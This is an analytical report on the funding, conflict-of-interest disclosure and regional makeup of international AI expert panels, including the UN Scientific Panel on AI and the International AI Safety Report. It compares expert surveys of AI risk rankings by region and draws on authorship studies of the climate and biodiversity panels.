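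## Who pays for the panels and the experts' employers?

The UN Panel's 40 members serve without pay. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described each seat as a "non-remunerated position". In the three months before its July 2026 report, the panel held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Most members draw salaries from universities and about eight from companies, so their employers paid for much of the time they spent on this work.

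The money behind an expert body can come from its own budget, from the salaries that the experts' employers pay, and from the grants that fund those employers. The contributor list of the 2026 International AI Safety Report gives the experts' employers but not the grants. It places Sam Manning at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Richard Moulange at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Both organisations appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which lists grants that a single donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was advised to make.

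### The UN Panel's donors

The General Assembly created the panel without new money. Its resolution asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources". At a press conference, a South African reporter asked António Guterres how this would work when the UN was talking about running out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue. Guterres said he had no doubt that the UN would find funding for a purpose of global interest, according to the UN transcript.

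The last page of the United Nations report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund set up by the founder of eBay, for "financial and in-kind contributions". The panel could not have done its work without them, according to the same page. Other UN bodies supplied people, including nine rapporteurs from agencies such as UNESCO and three editors from the United Nations University.

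Within days, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised this acknowledgement in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that the panel's report doesn't state the amounts, the split between money and help in kind, or any conditions, and that it includes no declarations of individual members' interests. A reader can't tell whether the Omidyar fund paid for a few flights or half the secretariat. The researchers also find it awkward that three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth support a body that warns about the concentration of AI power, but add that "this is not evidence of capture".

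The UN applies its rules on conflicts of interest out of public view. According to its FAQ, panel members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. Each member has also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. A member could own shares in an AI company without breaking that promise. The disclosure rule would cover the shares, but nobody outside the UN can check the disclosures if the UN keeps them private.

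The UN has a stronger answer on who controls the text. According to the FAQ, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the findings don't need UN approval. The three editors answer to the panel on substance and to their university only on administrative matters. Tucker and colleagues still want a clearer separation, because the secretariat sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money goes to a particular piece of work.

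A pool would weaken the link between a donor and a chapter, but poorer governments are unlikely to volunteer much, so a pool of voluntary gifts could still have the same four donors. Spreading the cost more widely would probably require compulsory contributions from all member states, which the resolution avoided.

### How other bodies handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues compare three existing systems:

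- The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, has a searchable database of individual members' disclosure forms.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collects individual forms in confidence, and a standing committee reviews them.

The UN Panel's approach, as the FAQ describes it, is closest to the climate panel's, since members fill out disclosure forms that the public doesn't see. But the FAQ mentions no standing committee, and it doesn't explain who reads the disclosures or what happens when one reveals a problem, such as whether a member with a conflict must leave the room during a discussion or only record the conflict in writing.

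The climate panel's rules also have clearer authority behind them. Oweke points out that the climate panel and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, each have a plenary of all member states that decides on conflict-of-interest policy. The resolution that set up the UN Panel didn't specify how the Panel's rules of procedure would be written. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

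Tucker and colleagues recommend the medicines agency's approach, with itemised public declarations, a standing committee and rules on when a member must step aside. The comparison isn't exact, because a drug committee's opinion can decide whether one company may sell one product, so a member's shares in that company are an obvious problem. The UN Panel describes evidence about a whole industry and has no power to approve anything. A conflict there would be harder to spot and would probably affect the emphasis of a chapter.

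Public forms could also put off good candidates who don't want strangers reading about their finances. The UN would probably still have enough good candidates, since it received more than 2,600 applications for 40 seats. A compromise would be to publish employers, consulting work, company shares and research grants without the amounts, and leave family matters to a confidential committee.

Without such forms, outsiders can object only to ties that are already public. Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov over his job at Sberbank, which the public list of members shows. A consulting contract or a grant to a member's laboratory would have drawn no objection, because no public document mentions such ties.

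The International AI Safety Report has a similar gap between principle and practice. The UK government rules call for transparency about contributors' interests, but the 2026 edition's contributor list gives only names and institutions.

### What the British government buys from Mila

Britain pays for the International AI Safety Report largely through Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research institute. In August 2024, three months after the interim edition came out, the UK government signed a £200,000 contract with Mila for that edition and the full report that followed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology awarded the next contract, worth £720,000, in May 2025, with an expected end date of 31 March 2026. The department's April 2025 notice, *International Resource* (2025), explains that it needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who write the report,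 as well as designers, proofreaders and a copy-editor.

Neither contract went through an open competition. In 2025, the department's main reason was that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as Chair, and it said only a contract through his institute would create a direct link. Bengio is Chair by ministerial appointment, which the technology secretary had agreed to extend by 12 months.

A minister appoints the Chair, Bengio, who selects the writers, and his institute pays them with the ministry's money. This keeps officials at a distance from individual writers, whom they neither hire nor pay. It also gives Bengio considerable power, since a writer who disagrees with him depends on him for the appointment and, indirectly, the fee. The government can't overrule him on the text, but it can decline to renew his term or the contract.

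According to the April notice, the department had prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment. In British procurement, such an assessment covers conflicts in awarding the contract, so it does not replace declarations of interest by the writers.

If Mila had divided the £720,000 equally among the 33 writers, each would have received about £21,800. The real average must be lower, because the contract also covers designers and editors. The notices don't show how Mila divided the money, and a few writers may have worked on the report full-time while others worked on it for a few weeks. Either way, most of them probably relied on another income. The British government spends more than the contract amount, because its AI Security Institute also supplies most of the secretariat.

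### Who funds the writers' employers

More than half of the writers work at universities or research institutes. Large universities have so many sources of income that readers can learn little about any one researcher from a list of donors. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and $101,000 for a research group at the University of Toronto in its 2025 round. Oxford employs two of the writers and Toronto one, but money for one unit doesn't necessarily reach a colleague in another.

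Grants are more informative for the 12 writers at think tanks and other non-university research groups, because most of the 11 organisations they work at are small enough for a single large donor to matter. The table shows published support for six of the 11, which employ seven of the 12 writers.

| Organisation | 2026 writers | Recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Other published support |
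|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 1 | $756,000 (2025) | $2.8 million grant (June 2025) |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 1 | $565,000 (2025) | – |
| SaferAI | 1 | $311,000 (2025) | – |
| Apollo Research | 1 | $277,169 (2023) | – |
| Forethought | 2 | $103,000 (2025) | Endorsed to donors by Longview and Coefficient Giving |
| KIRA Center | 1 | – | €170,001–180,000 in donations (2025) |

At least five of the 11 organisations have had support from the same fund. They employ six writers, which is half of the think-tank group and 18% of the whole writing team. The count covers only two years of grants, so the true number may be higher. Carnegie, Concordia AI, Demos, Epoch AI and Telic Research don't appear in the 2025 list, but other rounds may include them.

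The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that some of the grants it recommends may never be paid. Part of the recommended money is in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. For the four organisations in the 2025 round, pledges make up $845,000 of the $1.735 million recommended. GovAI's share is nearly all pledges, and only $60,000 of it doesn't depend on other donors.

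A shared funder is also not always a major one. Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, sought $2.4 million to cover its basic budget to June 2027, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Tallinn's $103,000 is about 4% of that. GovAI had a much larger backer in the same year. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a grant of $2.8 million, nearly four times the most that Tallinn might give. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, made the grant on the advice of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

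Coefficient Giving has also endorsed Forethought and recommends it to donors in its network. This connects two of the 11 organisations to a second common source, though an endorsement may not lead to funding.

The KIRA Center in Berlin, which employs the core writer Philip Fox, has different donors, whose names are public because German law requires lobbying organisations to register. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the centre's entry in the parliament's lobbying register, shows that the GTR Foundation gave between €110,001 and €120,000 in 2025, or between 61% and 71% of all donations. A year earlier its share was between 20% and 29%, according to an older version of the entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025).

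The register also shows KIRA's lobbying aims, which a list of donors would not include. The centre campaigned for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, with binding duties for developers, and it wants Germany to create an AI security institute. In December 2025, two months before the report came out, the register named two people who lobby for the centre: Daniel Privitera, who advised Bengio on planning the edition, and Anton Leicht, one of the edition's informal reviewers. By June 2026 it named three, including Fox.

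Readers might want to know that some contributors to the report worked for an organisation campaigning on the same subject. It is not improper for a policy expert to have views on policy, and the report makes no recommendations. A think tank that raised less than €180,000 in a year has had to publish more about its donors than the UN Panel has about its own.

Some contributors also help distribute grants. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, listed as a writer under Carnegie Mellon University, was one of 12 evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Her group of three recommended $318,000 of GovAI's total. Another evaluator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, informally reviewed the report.

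Five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the draft are also in the 2025 grant list: GovAI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND and The Future Society. Counting the 30 by country or employer wouldn't show this connection.

### Selection or influence?

A donor can affect an expert report without telling anyone what to write. Suppose a donor who worries about losing control of AI funds several think tanks that share that worry. The think tanks hire more people, who publish more papers, and a team looking for specialists on the subject finds those people first. Researchers with other concerns may have left the field because nobody would pay them. The donor's priorities have then affected who was available, even though no one has changed their mind.

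In the 2025 grant round, each evaluator estimated how much good additional money would do for each applicant. Tallinn then decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The fund had two specialised groups of three evaluators, one for fairness and one for freedom, and expected each group to recommend between $2 million and $4 million. The final totals were $1.8 million for the fairness group and $14 million for the freedom group.

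Tallinn's preferences explain only part of that gap. The evaluators made their own judgements, and the process favoured applicants who accepted matching pledges. But Tallinn's trust in particular advisers also influenced the funding decisions, and a different donor with the same 12 evaluators would have funded a different set of organisations.

The grants were also more varied than one might expect from a single donor. Applications aimed at fairness, freedom or both received 45% of the money. The recipients include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for warning that advanced AI could end human life, and a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University, so two researchers with Tallinn's support could disagree about most things.

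Membership can also attract funding. On its fundraising page, *Donate*, Forethought lists its researchers' contributions to the International AI Safety Report among its achievements. A place on the writing team makes a think tank more attractive to donors, so writers' employers and grant recipients could overlap even if donors had no effect on who became a writer.

Whether five organisations out of 11 is a high figure depends on what share of all the groups that specialise in advanced AI the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported. If it has supported about half of them, a writing team drawn from those groups at random would show roughly the same overlap, and the figure would reflect the field's funding rather than Bengio's choice of writers. If it has supported only a tenth, the team would lean strongly towards the fund's grantees.

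A person's funding is weak evidence of what they will say. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism of the UN Panel's donors, has received grants from the Omidyar Network and disclosed this below the article. The critics also disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN Advisory Body, which proposed the panel, and that their laboratory has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. They still questioned the Omidyar fund's role and the UN's procedures.

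Showing that funding had changed experts' opinions would take a different kind of study. Researchers would have to find experts whose published views moved towards a funder's after a grant, and show that this happened more often than among similar experts who received no grant. The grant lists give dates and amounts, but mostly for grants to organisations, and general-support grants can't be traced to one person's salary. The comparison would be much easier if each writer and panel member declared their funding, with dates.

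## Do experts in different regions rank AI risks differently?

Adding members from more countries can change how a panel ranks risks only if experts from those countries rank them differently. In the UN Advisory Body's 2024 poll, African and Latin American experts were more worried than Western experts about most of the listed harms, but experts in all regions ranked the harms in a broadly similar order. The Delphi study of late 2025 offers little evidence either way, because only two of the participants who reported their region came from Africa.

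### The UN Advisory Body's poll

The UN Secretary-General's technology office polled experts for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI from 13 to 25 May 2024. It drew up the invitation list from its own contacts and the Advisory Body's, and kept inviting people while the poll was open, particularly from regions often left out of discussions of AI. The 348 experts who took part came from 68 countries. They rated how concerned they were, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months.

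Damage to the integrity of information worried the most people, with 78% concerned or very concerned. The figures were 75% for military use of AI by states, 74% for inequality arising from who owns and controls AI, 52% for harm to workers, 42% for AI systems taking unintended actions on their own, and 38% for AI systems interacting with each other in harmful ways.

An annex gives average scores by regional group. The Western group consists of western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The table shows each group's average, with the harm's rank within that group in brackets.

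| Harm | Western group (175 people) | Africa (67) | Asia-Pacific (63) | Latin America and the Caribbean (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 4.28 (1) | 4.23 (4) | 4.13 (1) | 4.03 (6) |
| Inequality from control of AI | 4.06 (2) | 4.29 (2) | 4.02 (2) | 4.20 (2=) |
| Military use by states | 4.03 (3) | 4.45 (1) | 3.93 (4) | 4.43 (1) |
| Malicious use by non-state groups | 4.00 (4) | 4.12 (5) | 3.95 (3) | 4.20 (2=) |
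| State use that harms individuals | 3.80 (5) | 4.10 (6) | 3.57 (9) | 4.00 (7) |
| Discrimination | 3.79 (6) | 4.24 (3) | 3.74 (7) | 4.17 (4) |
| Human rights violations | 3.70 (7) | 4.08 (7) | 3.51 (10) | 4.10 (5) |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 3.54 (8) | 3.94 (9) | 3.77 (6) | 3.90 (9) |
| Wrong information in critical fields | 3.53 (9) | 4.03 (8) | 3.87 (5) | 3.71 (10) |
| Environmental harm | 3.51 (10) | 3.87 (10) | 3.23 (13) | 3.62 (11) |
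| Violation of intellectual property | 3.49 (11) | 3.75 (11) | 3.69 (8) | 3.23 (13) |
| Harm to workers | 3.36 (12) | 3.58 (12) | 3.37 (11) | 3.96 (8) |
| Harmful interactions among AI systems | 3.04 (13) | 3.02 (14) | 3.00 (14) | 2.93 (14) |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 2.95 (14) | 3.32 (13) | 3.31 (12) | 3.33 (12) |

The rank correlation between the Western and African experts' orderings is 0.94, on a scale from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. Between the Western experts and those from either of the other two regions, it is 0.84. Every group, including the Western experts, ranked inequality from control of AI second, though it tied in Latin America. Of the 14 harms, this is the closest to the complaint that poor countries depend on foreign companies' models.

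The African scores are higher by an average of 0.28 points across the 14 harms. A general tendency to give higher scores doesn't affect the order of the risks, so a panel that only ranked them would miss it. A government deciding how much to spend on AI risks in total might want to know about it.

Some rankings still differ by region. African and Latin American experts ranked military use as the top risk, while the other two groups ranked information integrity first. Harm to workers came eighth in Latin America and eleventh or twelfth elsewhere.

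These results fit poorly with some common descriptions of regional concerns. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2024), a literature review, describes African and Asian concerns as centred on technological dependency, state control and socio-economic problems such as job displacement. In the poll, African experts ranked harm to workers twelfth of 14, the same as Western experts did, and Asia-Pacific experts worried less than the other three groups about states using AI against individuals. The poll asked experts directly, so it is better evidence of their views than a literature review. However, its 18-month horizon may have lowered the ranking of harm to workers, since an expert can expect AI to cause mass unemployment but not that soon.

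Experts from Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America all scored unintended autonomous actions by AI at about 3.3, compared with 2.95 in the Western group, so loss of control doesn't look like a mainly Western worry. No group ranked unintended autonomous actions higher than twelfth.

### How firm are the regional gaps?

The published totals imply a standard deviation of 1 to 1.3 points for a typical question, so individual answers varied widely. With that much variation, chance could easily produce a gap from the Western average of about 0.6 points for Eastern Europe, which had only 13 respondents, 0.4 to 0.5 points for Latin America, and 0.3 points for Africa. The UN Advisory Body advised caution about the Eastern European group.

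By this test, African experts were more worried than Western ones about seven of the 14 harms. The largest of these gaps, 0.50, was over wrong information in critical fields such as medicine. Only one Latin American gap, 0.60 for harm to workers, is clearly too large to be due to chance. The test assumes a random sample, but these experts came from a list of UN contacts, so even the clearer gaps may not hold for all African or Latin American experts.

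Scores differed more between men and women than between Western and non-Western experts. Women scored the harms 0.35 points higher than men on average, while non-Western experts scored them 0.13 points higher than Western experts. The Western and non-Western groups had similar shares of men and women, so neither gap explains the other. A panel with members from 40 countries could therefore still misrepresent experts' concerns if most of its members were men.

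The Advisory Body grouped respondents by nationality, and 38 of the 173 from outside the Western group lived in a Western-group country. It published no scores by residence, so the poll can't show whether a Kenyan researcher in London ranks risks more like researchers in Nairobi or those in London. Anyone deciding whether to count experts by nationality or by where they are based would want to know this. Respondents from outside the Western group were also more likely to work at universities (54% against 46%) and less likely to work in the private sector (25% against 33%), so part of the regional gap may come from their jobs.

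The choice of questions limited what the poll could detect. The Advisory Body's own report names technological dependency as an economic risk, but it was not among the 14 harms listed in the poll. Respondents could raise such concerns only in their own words. When asked which groups they particularly feared for, 46 of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer named the Global South.

The Advisory Body draws on this poll to argue for inclusive representation, but the data support that argument more strongly on how concerned experts are than on how they rank the harms. Half the respondents came from the Western group, which has about 12% of the world's people. If each group's scores were instead weighted by population (about 57% for Asia-Pacific, 19% for Africa, 8% for Latin America and the Caribbean, and 4% for Eastern Europe), the same five harms would still lead, with the second and third changing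 places. No harm would move more than two places. Wrong information in critical fields and harmful corporate use would move up, past human rights violations and state use that harms individuals.

### The Delphi study and its two Africans

Saeri and colleagues recruited their 272 experts from 37 countries by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, opening a public form, and approaching professional networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The researchers invited 826 people from the database or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them completed the survey.

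The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. For each risk they knew about, experts showed how much harm they expected over five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If an expert put 20 points on level 3, 60 on level 4 and 20 on level 5, the risk's expected severity would be 4.

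Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average, at 3.49. Power centralisation followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. These averages are for a scenario in which organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks.

Only 211 of the 272 experts gave a region. Of these, 91 (43.1%) were from North America, 76 (36.0%) from Europe, 17 from Asia, 15 from Oceania, six from the Middle East, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two (0.9%) from Africa. One was listed under "other".

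Africa's share of the experts is about one-twentieth of its share of the world's population, though the 61 people who gave no region may include more Africans. Oceania has more than seven times as many experts as Africa. Recruitment through personal networks may partly explain this, since three of the five core researchers have posts at the University of Queensland in Australia.

The paper reports no ratings by region, and none of its 14 supplementary files covers regional differences. The interactive charts in MIT's *Delphi findings* arrange the ratings by risk, level of severity and scenario. The researchers have made their data public, but a comparison based on two Africans and three Latin Americans would mostly reflect those five people's own views. Experts also rated only the risks they knew, about eight of the 24 on average, so many risks probably have no African rating.

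The rounds could also have hidden a regional difference, because participants could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. An African expert whose first answer differed from the rest would have seen a distribution that came mostly from North Americans and Europeans, and might have revised their answer to be closer to it. Anonymity reduces the pressure to defer to famous colleagues, but people can still feel pressure to agree with a large majority.

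### How far could African members move the ranking?

Suppose African experts scored one risk a full point higher than everyone else did. The panel's average for that risk would rise by the African share of the panel multiplied by the size of the difference:

- At the Delphi study's actual share of 0.9%, the average would rise by 0.009, or about 0.01.
- At Africa's 19.1% share of world population, it would rise by about 0.19.

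First and fifth place in the Delphi ranking are only 0.05 apart. False information is fifth, 0.03 behind power centralisation, so a rise of 0.01 would not change its rank, but a rise of 0.19 would move it to first. The larger rise would also move a risk that scored 3.31, well outside the top five, above the current top three.

The UN poll suggests a difference smaller than a full point. Its largest gap between the African and Western averages for any harm was half a point, and much of that came from the African experts' higher scores in general. Without this tendency, which raises every harm alike, the gaps are at most about 0.3 points in either direction. If African experts' share of a panel matched Africa's share of world population, a gap of that size would move the panel's average by about 0.06 points. That is enough to reorder the Delphi study's top five but not to bring in a risk from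 far down the list. The comparison is rough, because the UN poll measured concern and the Delphi study measured expected severity.

The order of the top five risks was not very certain. Saeri and colleagues estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 12.8% for false information (8.9% to 18.1%). Even these two intervals overlap, so another panel with the same mix of countries might have ranked the risks differently.

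The ranking also depended on the question asked. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity, a difference of 12 places. Part of the reason may be that all the experts could choose any risk as a top concern, while only those with relevant knowledge rated its severity. By comparison, no harm in the UN poll differed by more than five places between the Western group and any of the other three groups in the table.

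The regional mix of experts is also a poor explanation for the biggest difference between the two surveys. Dangerous capabilities tied for first in the Delphi study, but unintended autonomous actions came near the bottom of the UN poll. The categories don't match exactly, but both concern what advanced AI systems might do. If the Delphi result came from having so many North Americans and Europeans, Western experts in the UN poll should have ranked autonomous actions high, but they ranked them last. The date, the longer time horizon and the selection of AI risk specialists are more likely reasons.

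### What newspapers and governments emphasise

News coverage offers a larger sample than any poll of experts. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to identify and classify the harms described, and it found harms in 16,312 articles.

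The order was again similar across regions. Societal risks, such as job losses, deception and election interference, came first everywhere, and risks to legal rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination, came second. Among articles that described harms, the share mentioning societal risks ranged from 43.0% in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa. Existential risks, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2% of articles worldwide. They were least common in Africa and most common in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%.

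An outlet's politics could matter more than its region. The share of articles covering legal rights ranged from 29.5% in Asia to 38.3% in Oceania. In Europe, it was 34.3% overall but 52.1% in left-leaning outlets.

The African figures come from a small and uneven sample. Only 1,693 of the articles collected, or 4%, came from Africa. More than half of those were Nigerian, and the rest came from South Africa, Kenya and Uganda. The United States supplied 43% of the total and Latin America none. The search also covered only articles in English, so it missed most of what people in many of these countries read.

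GPT-4o's classification is weakest on the topics that matter most to the argument about inclusion. Two of the researchers tested it by labelling 1,060 descriptions of harm by hand, and it correctly identified only 27% of those they had labelled as risks to do with structure and power. Allaham and colleagues left this category out of the regional comparison, along with one on unequal access to AI. Their results therefore can't show whether African newspapers write more than others about either concentrated power or unequal access. The published instructions to the model also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently by mistake. The model still found 95% of the examples that the researchers had labelled as existential, so it probably relied on the category's name.

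Even if every article were classified correctly, the results would measure news coverage rather than expert judgement. Editors choose stories that are new and likely to interest readers, and an article counts the same whether it treats a harm as trivial or catastrophic. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the technology industry's influence and shared ideas of what is newsworthy may make coverage more alike across countries. If so, expert opinion could differ considerably between countries with similar coverage.

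Government documents, by contrast, can make a region's concerns look narrower than those of its experts. Iluobe and Selvan read national strategies, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. Where these texts discussed risk, they mostly covered disinformation, privacy, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Few dealt at length with concentrated power, technological dependency or the dangers of more capable AI. Kenya's strategy was a partial exception because it referred to "data colonialism" and the power of platforms. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, put the more common view bluntly when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

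African experts in the UN poll, by contrast, ranked inequality from control of AI second. A government may leave such a risk out of its strategy even if its own advisers take it seriously, because it wants investment from the companies concerned or sees little it can do about them. Iluobe and Selvan point out that disinformation and privacy violations are easier to act on because they have identifiable victims and fit existing regulation. They also warn that strategies often set goals that governments lack the capacity to meet.

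The choice of document can change a country's rating. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as medium-high in Ethiopia's strategy but low in its speeches and press releases. They assessed each text against set criteria, which is reasonable for a small collection but leaves room for judgement. Anyone who used government texts to predict what an Ethiopian panel member would say could reach different conclusions depending on which document they read.

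### More recent surveys

Large business surveys report regional rankings, but they treat AI as a single item. In the 2025 edition of the insurer AXA's annual survey, 3,600 experts in 57 countries ranked AI and big data fourth among all emerging risks, according to Atlas Magazine's *AXA releases 12th edition Future Risks Report*. Climate change came first overall, but AXA's *2025 Future Risks Report* (2025) put geopolitical instability first in Europe and cybersecurity first in Africa. Experts in different regions can therefore disagree about the top risk, at least when the list covers every kind of risk.

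Businesses in different regions ranked the overall risk from AI similarly. Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026) placed AI second in the Americas, in Asia Pacific, and in Africa and the Middle East, and third in Europe. Businesses that named AI as a top risk could still have had different harms in mind, such as fraud for a bank in Lagos or lawsuits for a manufacturer in Ohio.

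*Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) covers one AI risk in more detail, but 91% of its 54 experts worked in Europe or North America. About five worked elsewhere, which is too few for any regional comparison.

A survey comparing regions would need more people from each. If answers varied as much as they did in the UN poll, detecting a half-point gap four times out of five would take about 80 experts per region, and detecting a 0.3-point gap as often would take about 230. The UN poll had 67 Africans and 30 Latin Americans, and the Delphi study had two Africans and three Latin Americans. Such a survey should record where respondents work as well as their nationality, and let them add risks to the list before anyone rates it, so that concerns such as technological dependency can be ranked.

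## What have counts of climate and biodiversity authors shown?

Climate panels have a much longer record than AI panels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report in 1990, and scholars have since counted its authors by country, employer, training and choice of co-authors. These counts are more detailed than any for AI panels, but there is much less evidence that the authors' origins affect the reports' content.

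### Workplace and citizenship

*IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, counted more than 660 authors from 90 countries for the IPCC's seventh set of main reports, due by 2029. A record 42% of them work at institutions in the Global South. By citizenship, they split evenly between South and North, so about 50 more authors are Southern by citizenship than by workplace. The UN Panel has a similar gap between where members are citizens and where they are based.

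The IPCC lists both a country of work and a citizenship for each author, so the two are easy to compare. British institutions have the most authors (59), followed by American ones (55), but 28 of those at British institutions are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Counting by workplace can also make a Southern country look better represented than its citizens are. Thirteen authors work in Saudi Arabia, but only five are Saudi. Carbon Brief counts all of Asia except Japan as part of the South, so a European working in Riyadh would count as Southern by workplace.

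An IPCC author's listed citizenship can differ from the country where they work. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst with French and Algerian citizenship, lives and works in Paris. Tandon (2023) reports in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* that she first applied through France, where officials warned her that the competition would be extremely tough, and that Algeria then nominated her with French support. The IPCC lists her as an Algerian citizen working in France.

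The table also includes figures from a third analysis, *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team* (Tandon, 2025). Citizenship figures aren't available for the early reports.

| IPCC report | Authors at Southern institutions | Authors with Southern citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment, 1990 | 10–11% | – |
| Special report on land, 2019 | 50% | – |
| Sixth assessment, 2021–2023 | 38% | – |
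| Special report on cities, due 2027 | 40% | 53% |
| Seventh assessment, due by 2029 | 42% | 50% |

The Southern share hasn't risen steadily. *Science for implementation*, a study of practitioners who work on IPCC reports, found only small changes in regional representation between the fifth and sixth assessments. Much of the long-term change came from a fall in the American share, from almost 30% of authors in 1990 to around 10% in the sixth assessment. The American share has fallen again since President Trump ordered some federal scientists to stop work on the IPCC. The sixth assessment had 74 American authors when Carbon Brief counted them in 2018, 19 more than the seventh. Adding 19 Americans to the seventh assessment's total would lower the Southern share to about 41%, which would still be a record.

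The South remains under-represented relative to its population. It has 84% of the world's people, but its share of authors in the seventh assessment is 0.5 times its population share when counted by workplace and 0.6 times when counted by citizenship.

The IPCC's authors still come from a much wider spread of countries than the International AI Safety Report's writers. Based on Tandon's totals for the five countries with the most authors, the IPCC's effective number of countries is between about 21 and 37, depending on how the other 85 countries share the remaining places. For the 2026 AI report's writers, it is 3.5. Size explains part of the difference, since a team of 33 can't include people from 90 countries, but it could include people from far more countries than it does.

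### Why some countries have no authors

In *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011) counted 4,394 authors across the four assessments from 1990 to 2007 and tried to explain the pattern of participation. Europe and North America supplied about three-quarters of the authors (73% according to the paper's highlights, more than 75% according to its abstract). About 45% of countries had never had an author, all of them outside Annex I, the UN climate treaty's list of industrialised countries.

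The researchers then used negative binomial regression, which suits counts where many countries have no authors and a few have hundreds. It estimates how the expected number of authors changes with one characteristic of a country when the others are held constant. Income per person, population, levels of higher education and the use of English all made a significant difference. Among countries outside Annex I, participation was 2.5 times greater in those that speak English.

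This method also changes which regions look under-represented. African countries had more authors than their population, income and education would predict, while Asian and South American countries had fewer. The small island states of Oceania were furthest below the model's prediction. Africa could therefore have too few authors for its population but more than expected once income and education are included. Comparing authors with population alone measures how fairly people are represented, while including income and education comes closer to testing whether the IPCC overlooks qualified candidates. A similar model for AI panels would need data on far more than 40 members to give useful results.

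IPBES, the biodiversity panel, began in 2012 with a stated commitment to balanced teams. In *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment* (2018), Timpte, Montana and colleagues analysed about 1,000 experts chosen for IPBES's first work programme. The UN's Western group supplied 34% of them, Asia-Pacific 21%, Latin America and the Caribbean 18%, Africa 17% and eastern Europe 10%. Asia's share of experts was the furthest below its share of world population, as on the UN Panel.

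Ninety-one governments had successful nominees, but ten supplied 42% of the 761 experts chosen from government nominations. France had the most with 46, followed by Japan with 39 and South Africa with 35. Regional totals can hide such concentration, since South Africa alone accounted for a large part of Africa's experts.

Many of these figures count experts under the country that nominated them, which may be neither where they work nor where they hold citizenship. In 2017 IPBES removed experts' affiliations and nominating bodies from its website and listed their nationality and gender instead, so anyone comparing workplaces after that had to find them elsewhere.

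### Where authors trained and with whom they publish

Authors from different continents may have studied in the same department. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) looked for such links among the people who wrote the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions (272 by Tandon's count). They traced where these authors had trained and worked, and mapped which of them had written papers together.

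American and British institutions dominated the authors' training. A small number of authors wrote together regularly. Europeans often collaborated with colleagues in large emerging economies, while Americans collaborated more with one another. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, and the humanities were almost absent. Corbera and colleagues concluded that the idea that wider geographic participation brings a wider range of viewpoints "may not be as sound as previously thought".

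IPBES has a similar pattern. About 80% of the experts selected in its first two rounds had a doctorate as their last degree, and Timpte and colleagues report that many of those from developing countries had earned it in Europe or the United States. They call this a form of homogenisation.

A single country label can leave out much of an author's career. José Antonio Marengo Orsini, who has worked on eight IPCC reports, was born in Peru, earned his doctorate in the United States and works in Brazil, which has always nominated him. He counts as Brazilian by workplace but American by training.

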